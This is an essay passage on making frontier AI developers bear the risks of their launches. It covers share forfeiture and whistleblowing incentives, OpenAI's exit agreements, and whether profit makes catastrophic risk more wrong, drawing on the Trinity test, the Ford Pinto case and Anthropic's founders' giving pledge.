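Lawmakers can ban companies from promising to cover their executives' and employees' losses. British regulators forbid firms to pay their employees' fines, and the American clawback rule forbids companies to compensate executives for the pay they return. The Future of Life Institute's bill cancels only agreements by people "other than a frontier AI developer" to cover a developer's liability, so a developer could still indemnify its own chief executive. The bill's findings suggest that the clause is aimed at contracts that pass the risk on to business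 customers. Read literally, it might also cancel developers' liability insurance, which Weil and Trout want to make compulsory, because an insurer also promises to cover a developer's liability.

### A researcher with $20 million in shares

Suppose a researcher at the company in the first worked example owns $20 million of its shares. A successful launch would raise their value to $25 million. The launch might instead cause a serious incident that cuts the share price by a tenth, or a disaster that makes the shares worthless. The company could make her forfeit half of her shares after an incident. Or it could sell half of them now and keep the $10 million in a safe outside account, and she would lose that money after an incident or a disaster.

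| | Ordinary shares | Half forfeited after an incident | Half in an outside account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful launch | +$5 million | +$5 million | +$2.5 million |
| Serious incident | −$2 million | −$11 million | −$11 million |
| Disaster that ruins the company | −$20 million | −$20 million | −$20 million |
| Her break-even risk for an incident | 71% | 31% | 19% |
| Her break-even risk for a disaster | 20% | 20% | 11% |

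The forfeiture rule makes her much more careful about incidents that the company would survive. It doesn't make her more careful about a disaster, because she would lose nothing by forfeiting half of a worthless stake. The outside account helps with both, mainly because it halves what she gains from success. Even so, she would accept almost four times the risk of disaster that society should.

Her break-even risk also matters less if she has little control over the launch. Suppose she is one of several thousand employees, and her taking extra care would cut the chance of an incident by 0.1 percentage points. Avoiding that much risk is worth about $2,000 to her with ordinary shares and $11,000 with the forfeiture rule. That might compensate her for a few late nights, but not for a damaged career if her managers resented the delay. Forfeiture would affect the few people who can stop a launch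 more. It would also have to cover former staff, or employees could escape it by leaving before the danger appeared.

### When exposure encourages silence

OpenAI's old exit agreements put employees' vested equity at risk to stop them from criticising the company after they left, rather than to make them bear losses. The agreements also forbade them to reveal that the terms existed. Kokotajlo, who refused to sign, had about $1.7 million at stake.

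After Vox published the terms, Sam Altman said he was embarrassed, had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then reported that his signature was on company documents that gave OpenAI the power to do so. The company released most former employees from their promises.

The threat could have silenced employees even if OpenAI never carried it out, because they had to decide whether to speak before they knew what the company would do. If a company decides what counts as a safety failure, it could misuse a forfeiture rule in the same way, for example by treating a leak to the press as one. An outside trustee or regulator would be a safer judge. California's SB 53 now bars frontier developers from using contracts to prevent certain safety staff from reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities.

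A forfeiture rule can encourage silence even if the company never abuses it. Suppose the researcher discovers an incident that nobody else has noticed. Reporting it would cost her $10 million, ignoring any fall in the share price. If the penalty for hiding it is her whole $20 million stake, she is better off hiding it whenever the chance of discovery is below 50%. If that chance is 25%, the penalty would have to exceed $40 million to deter her. That is more than she has, so she is judgment-proof, like Shavell's utility.

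Her colleagues would have the same reason to keep quiet, and other companies can't learn from an incident that is kept secret. One remedy is to waive the forfeiture for anyone who reports promptly, or to pay a reward. This weakens deterrence somewhat, because a careless researcher could cause an incident, report it and keep her shares. It may still be worthwhile when only insiders can see the early warnings. Regulators can also punish attempts to silence people. In 2018 Britain fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower.

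## Does private profit make the same risk worse?

Clawbacks, forfeiture and double liability address how little AI developers would personally lose in a disaster, but many people object just as strongly to how much developers would gain from success. Suppose two laboratories are about to launch the same AI system, with the same benefits and the same small chance of killing a great many people. Staff at the first earn ordinary salaries whatever happens, while staff at the second will become billionaires if the launch succeeds. Most of us would probably judge the second laboratory more harshly, even though both pose the same danger to everyone else.

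Profit may matter only as a sign that a laboratory has underestimated the risk. People who expect to get rich are more likely to underestimate the danger, so the true risk at the second laboratory is probably higher than its staff think. If that is the only problem, an independent check of the risk would answer the objection. But profit may also make taking the risk more wrong, even if everyone agreed on how large the risk was.

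### The Trinity test

Some physicists building the first atomic bomb in the US Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Most thought this very unlikely. Three physicists studied the question and agreed, but they wrote that further work was "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. The project held its first test, Trinity, in July 1945. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited.

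The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström retells this story as a precedent for AI. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he points out that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 also ended a discussion of dangerous abilities by asking for further research, and that OpenAI released the model anyway. The physicists' report suggests that a little doubt remained even after the test, but it is dated 1946, so the project's leaders can't have read it beforehand and ignored it.

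Nobody stood to make a fortune from the Trinity nuclear test, so if it was wrong to run even a tiny risk of killing everyone, the wrong didn't depend on profit. The physicists had other powerful motives, including the war and the appeal of the problem itself. Robert Oppenheimer, who led their laboratory, said that deep things in science "are found because it was possible to find them".

The comparison with AI is imperfect. An elected government was responsible for Trinity, although it kept the project secret from voters. Physicists could also largely settle the question of danger by calculation, but nobody can yet predict what a new AI system will do that way.

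### Häggström's taxi

Häggström's own argument does not depend on profit either. He imagines a taxi carrying you and two members of your family towards a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would say no. Häggström compares this with Sam Altman's decision whether to release GPT-5. He says that in Altman's case nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk, far more could be gained or lost, and, unlike the taxi driver, Altman does not ask the people he would put at risk.

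He thinks all three differences give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has. Higher stakes are the least convincing reason, because the possible benefits are larger too. Saving five minutes is a trivial gain, but a patient might sensibly accept a 1% risk of death for an operation that could cure her.

Häggström doesn't say how much risk would be acceptable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept at most a 2% chance of extinction from AI development as a whole, a number he calls his "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. After 35 releases that each carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct. Even a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means 8,000 deaths on average, though he hesitates to rely on calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. He thinks the present risk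 is far above any reasonable limit, and that developers should have to prove otherwise before they release a model.

He accepts that AI companies can't get informed consent the way doctors do. If each of eight billion people had a veto, almost no large project could go ahead. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

Häggström suggests four reasons why company leaders continue despite the danger. They think someone else would do it anyway, they believe humanity is better off if their company gets there first, they are confident they can handle the problem, and they respond to market incentives. Only the last is about money. By his argument, a charity would also be wrong to take the same risk, so anyone who thinks profit makes the risk worse needs a further argument.

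### Ford's fuel tank

Courts have sometimes punished companies more heavily for endangering people to save money. In May 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and another car hit it from behind. The Pinto's fuel tank burst and the car caught fire. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was disfigured for life. The California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981) upheld these awards:

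| | Jury's verdict | Final award |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for Grimshaw | $2.84 million | $2.52 million |
| Compensation for the Gray family | $0.67 million | $0.56 million |
| Punitive damages for Grimshaw | $125 million | $3.5 million |

The law firm Horvitz & Levy explains that the two sides negotiated the compensation down after the verdict, and the trial judge cut the punitive damages. The Grays received no punitive damages because California did not allow them in lawsuits over a death. The final punitive award was about 0.05% of Ford's net worth (the court's opinion gives a figure ten times too small).

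The court reasoned that a manufacturer may find it cheaper to compensate victims than to fix a defect. In April 1971 Ford managers had discussed a report estimating that the company would save $20.9 million by waiting until 1976 to protect its cars' fuel tanks. If every accident cost Ford as much as this one, compensation alone would wipe out that saving after seven accidents. Adding the reduced punitive damages would lower the number to four, and adding the jury's original award would lower it to one.

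Most people know the Pinto case for a different document, a cost-benefit analysis that put a price on human life. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) reported that Ford had delayed improvements for eight years because they weren't profitable under that analysis. The article also printed the calculation, which sets the $137 million cost of changing 12.5 million vehicles, at $11 each, against savings of $49.5 million from preventing 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 vehicle fires. It values each life at $200,000.

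The law professor Gary Schwartz corrected this story in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). The memo was about fuel leaking when cars rolled over, not when another car hit them from behind. It covered vehicles from every manufacturer, and compared costs and benefits to society, not the cost of repairs with the cost of lawsuits. Ford wrote it in 1973 to argue against a proposed federal rule, and used the regulator's figure for the value of a life. By then the Pinto had been on sale for more than two years, so the memo can't explain its design.

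The Pinto was also not unusually deadly overall. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) cites Schwartz's figures of 7.0 fatal accidents involving fire per million Pintos each year and 7.3 per million small cars in general. In another set of figures, the Pinto's rate of deaths in rear-end collisions with fire was about 22% higher than that of comparable cars, though Schwartz thought these numbers were hard to interpret.

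Schwartz still found it plausible that Ford rejected safety improvements because of their cost, knowing that more people would die. A stronger bumper, a smoother axle housing and two kinds of reinforcement would have made the Pinto safer for about $9 a car. Every carmaker has to stop spending on safety at some point, and the evidence suggests that Ford stopped too early. The appeal court was harsher, partly because it had to interpret disputed evidence in the victims' favour. It said Ford had shown "callous disregard of public safety" to maximise profits.

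Schwartz also thought that many companies avoid weighing costs against safety because juries find the practice unconscionable. If he is right, juries that punish companies for making this calculation discourage them from writing it down. That makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a company stopped spending on safety too early.

### Making sure that a wrong does not pay

English law refers to profit more explicitly. In *Rookes v. Barnard* (1964), union officials had threatened a strike to make an airline dismiss a draughtsman who had left the union. Lord Devlin, a judge in the House of Lords, used the case to restrict exemplary damages, the English term for punitive damages. Unless a statute allowed them, courts could award them only for oppressive conduct by government officials or for conduct that the wrongdoer had calculated would earn him more than he would have to pay in compensation.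 In the second kind of case, the purpose of the extra damages is to teach the wrongdoer that "tort does not pay".

This rule makes sense even if profit doesn't make a wrong any worse. A company that expects to earn $10 million from a wrong and pay $2 million in compensation will commit it again unless the court removes the difference, whereas someone who injures a neighbour out of spite may have no gain to remove. Devlin did not regard profit as the only reason for extra punishment, since he also allowed it for officials who abuse their power, and they may earn nothing from doing so.

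### Does profit add a wrong or only signal one?

Profit can bias the people who estimate the risk. Company staff decide how many tests to run, which experts to believe and when to stop looking. Suppose the evidence on a new model is consistent with any risk of disaster between 1% and 5%. In the first worked example, where society's limit was 2.9%, an estimate of 2% would justify the launch but 4% would not. A researcher whose shares will rise sharply after the launch can settle on 2% without lying. For the same reason, we don't let judges hear cases about companies they own shares in, however honest they are.

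But ideology and rivalry between states can bias people just as strongly. The physicists at Trinity, for example, were trying to win a war. A founder who believes she must build superintelligence before a less careful rival does may be harder to persuade than one who only wants money, because a fine or a different bonus scheme can change the incentives of a founder who wants money. Profit isn't the only source of bias, but that doesn't make it harmless, and someone at a frontier company may have all four of Häggström's motives at once. In any case, the bias objection only makes profit a warning sign, and it would largely disappear if outsiders with no stake measured the risk and could stop the launch.

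A more direct moral objection is that the company treats other people's safety as a means to its own gain. The obvious reply is that the danger to those people is the same whatever the company's motive. A virus made with the help of an AI system would be just as deadly if the system's developer were a charity.

The objection also fits some decisions better than others. A kidnapper needs his victim to make money, but an AI company would earn just as much from a launch if bystanders were out of danger, so it isn't using them, though it may be ignoring them. The objection fits better when a company saves money on safety. In the worked example, $30 billion of testing would have cut the risk of disaster by one percentage point, which was worth $103 billion to society. A company that skips the testing keeps $30 billion by leaving other people in more danger. That seems worse than skipping it because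 of an honest mistake, and it is evidence about whether to trust the company next time. But the public would have the same reason to require the testing in either case.

The third argument is about who keeps the money. Suppose your neighbour rents your garden to a film crew while you are on holiday, and the crew leave it as they found it. You have lost nothing, but you could fairly say the rent should be yours. A company that exposes people to a risk without asking them, and keeps the profit, has arguably done something similar with their safety. This objection doesn't depend on the company's motives or on whether its risk estimate was right, so it is the best candidate for a wrong that profit adds to that of imposing the risk.

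The best reply is that profit may reflect benefits to customers. People pay an AI company because they want what it sells, whereas the neighbour gave you nothing. If innovators really keep only about 2% of the value they create, almost all of it already goes to others. This is a good answer to customers, but a poor one to someone who never uses the product and gains nothing from its effect on the economy, yet would die in the same catastrophe.

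### When nothing goes wrong

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, the day after the date on Häggström's paper. No catastrophe followed, but that doesn't prove the release was reasonable. If the taxi driver jumped the bridge at a 1% risk of failure while his passengers were asleep, he would probably land safely, and they could still be angry when they woke up.

But people impose risks on one another all the time, and nobody expects payment from every driver who passes without hitting them. Drivers' risks are small and roughly mutual, and nearly everyone benefits from roads. The risks from frontier AI are much less mutual, because a few companies impose them and most people have no comparable power to endanger those companies.

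A risk can be unfair without being excessive. Suppose the launch in the first worked example carried only a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. If a life is worth $1 million, as assumed earlier, the risk costs each person $1, or $8 billion in total. The launch would bring $200 billion to shareholders and $100 billion to customers, so it is well worth the risk. But the shareholders pay nothing to the eight billion people they endangered, even though they could give each of them $1 and still have $192 billion.

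People who never become customers share the risk but get none of the customers' $100 billion gain. A defender of the company would say that it has already paid, because the gain averages $12.50 for each person on Earth, far more than the $1 cost of the risk. Non-customers still have a reasonable complaint, even though the launch was a good idea and nobody was hurt. The complaint is modest, and $1 each might settle it for most of them.

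At a risk of one in 10,000, fair payment would be $100 per person, or $800 billion in total. The launch is worth less than that to shareholders and customers combined, so it should not happen, even if the profits were shared more fairly. The distribution of profit therefore matters most when the risk is low enough to justify, and arguing about it in other cases can distract from the stronger objection that the risk outweighs the benefits.

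### Changing who gets the money

Another way to test the arguments is to keep the launch and its risk exactly the same and change only who profits:

| Does the objection survive? | Money biases the people who judge the risk | The company gains by endangering others | A few people keep the proceeds | Nobody asked those exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody profits | No | Not financially | No | Yes |
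| Founders give away most of their shares | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Everyone owns an equal stake | Mostly no | Much less | No | Yes, unless they can vote |

If nobody profited, the case would resemble the Trinity nuclear test. Pride, rivalry and curiosity could still distort the estimate of the risk. Altman, for instance, wants to keep running OpenAI although he owns almost none of it. Häggström's objection would still apply in full, because nobody has asked the people in danger whether they accept the risk.

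Anthropic's seven cofounders have pledged to give 80% of their shares to charity. In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", according to Fortune (2026). The pledge is thus a response to inequality rather than to the danger of catastrophe. It was worth $112 billion at the offer price, but Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, notes that it isn't legally binding and that the founders haven't decided when or to whom they will give. They can't sell most of their shares for up to a year after the listing.

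Even if the founders keep their promise, they will be extremely rich. The fifth of the shares that each founder would keep was worth about $4 billion at the offer price, more than the $3.7 billion that Forbes estimated for each founder's whole fortune in January.

The pledge does little to reduce bias. A founder who will give away 80% of her shares, and who cares only about the rest, stands to gain or lose a fifth as much from a launch, so her break-even risk in the worked example is still 20%. If she also cares about the charities, she has another reason to want a high share price. However, the pledge is some evidence that she isn't motivated mainly by money.

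It does more to answer the complaint about who keeps the proceeds. Divided evenly among the world's population, $112 billion would come to $14 each. If a life is valued at $1 million, that would compensate each person for a 14-in-a-million risk of death. Canelakes reports that employees' pledges, the company's matching gifts and its Public Benefit Fund would add about $136 billion at the offer price, bringing the total to $31 each. However, the donors will choose causes they believe in rather than divide the money evenly. This may do far more good than giving everyone $31, but it is not the same as paying people for a risk.

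Amodei's essay went further than the founders' pledge, which covers only wealth. In a passage quoted in the blog post *soup of numbers and operations*, he wrote that those leading the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power". Sataua (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that a founder could give away 98% of her shares and still help to direct the founders' 50.1% of the shareholder vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust limits that power by electing most of the board, but its trustees don't formally represent the people at risk.

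Giving everyone an equal stake would change more. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Altman had met Senator Bernie Sanders to discuss a plan for the public to own part of companies such as OpenAI, through a fund that would share out the gains. In an extreme version of that plan, all eight billion people would own equal shares of the $800 billion company in the worked example, with its 5% risk of a $10 trillion disaster. A successful launch would be worth $37.50 to the average person, counting both shares and benefits to customers, while a disaster would cost them $1,250. The average expected loss would be about $27 per person, so owners who understood the odds would vote against the launch, which private shareholders favoured when they ignored most of the damage.

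If everyone owned an equal share of the company, nobody could complain that a few people were keeping the proceeds. But the danger would still be unequal, since a pandemic would kill some owners and spare others. People also couldn't escape the risk by declining their shares, so a company that handed out shares without votes would still be imposing that risk without anyone's consent.

If the scheme gave people votes, it would come close to the democratic consent that Häggström wants. People who voted no would still face the danger, just as the losing side in any election has to live with the result. A US national fund would also leave out most of the people at risk, because Americans are only about 4% of the world's population.
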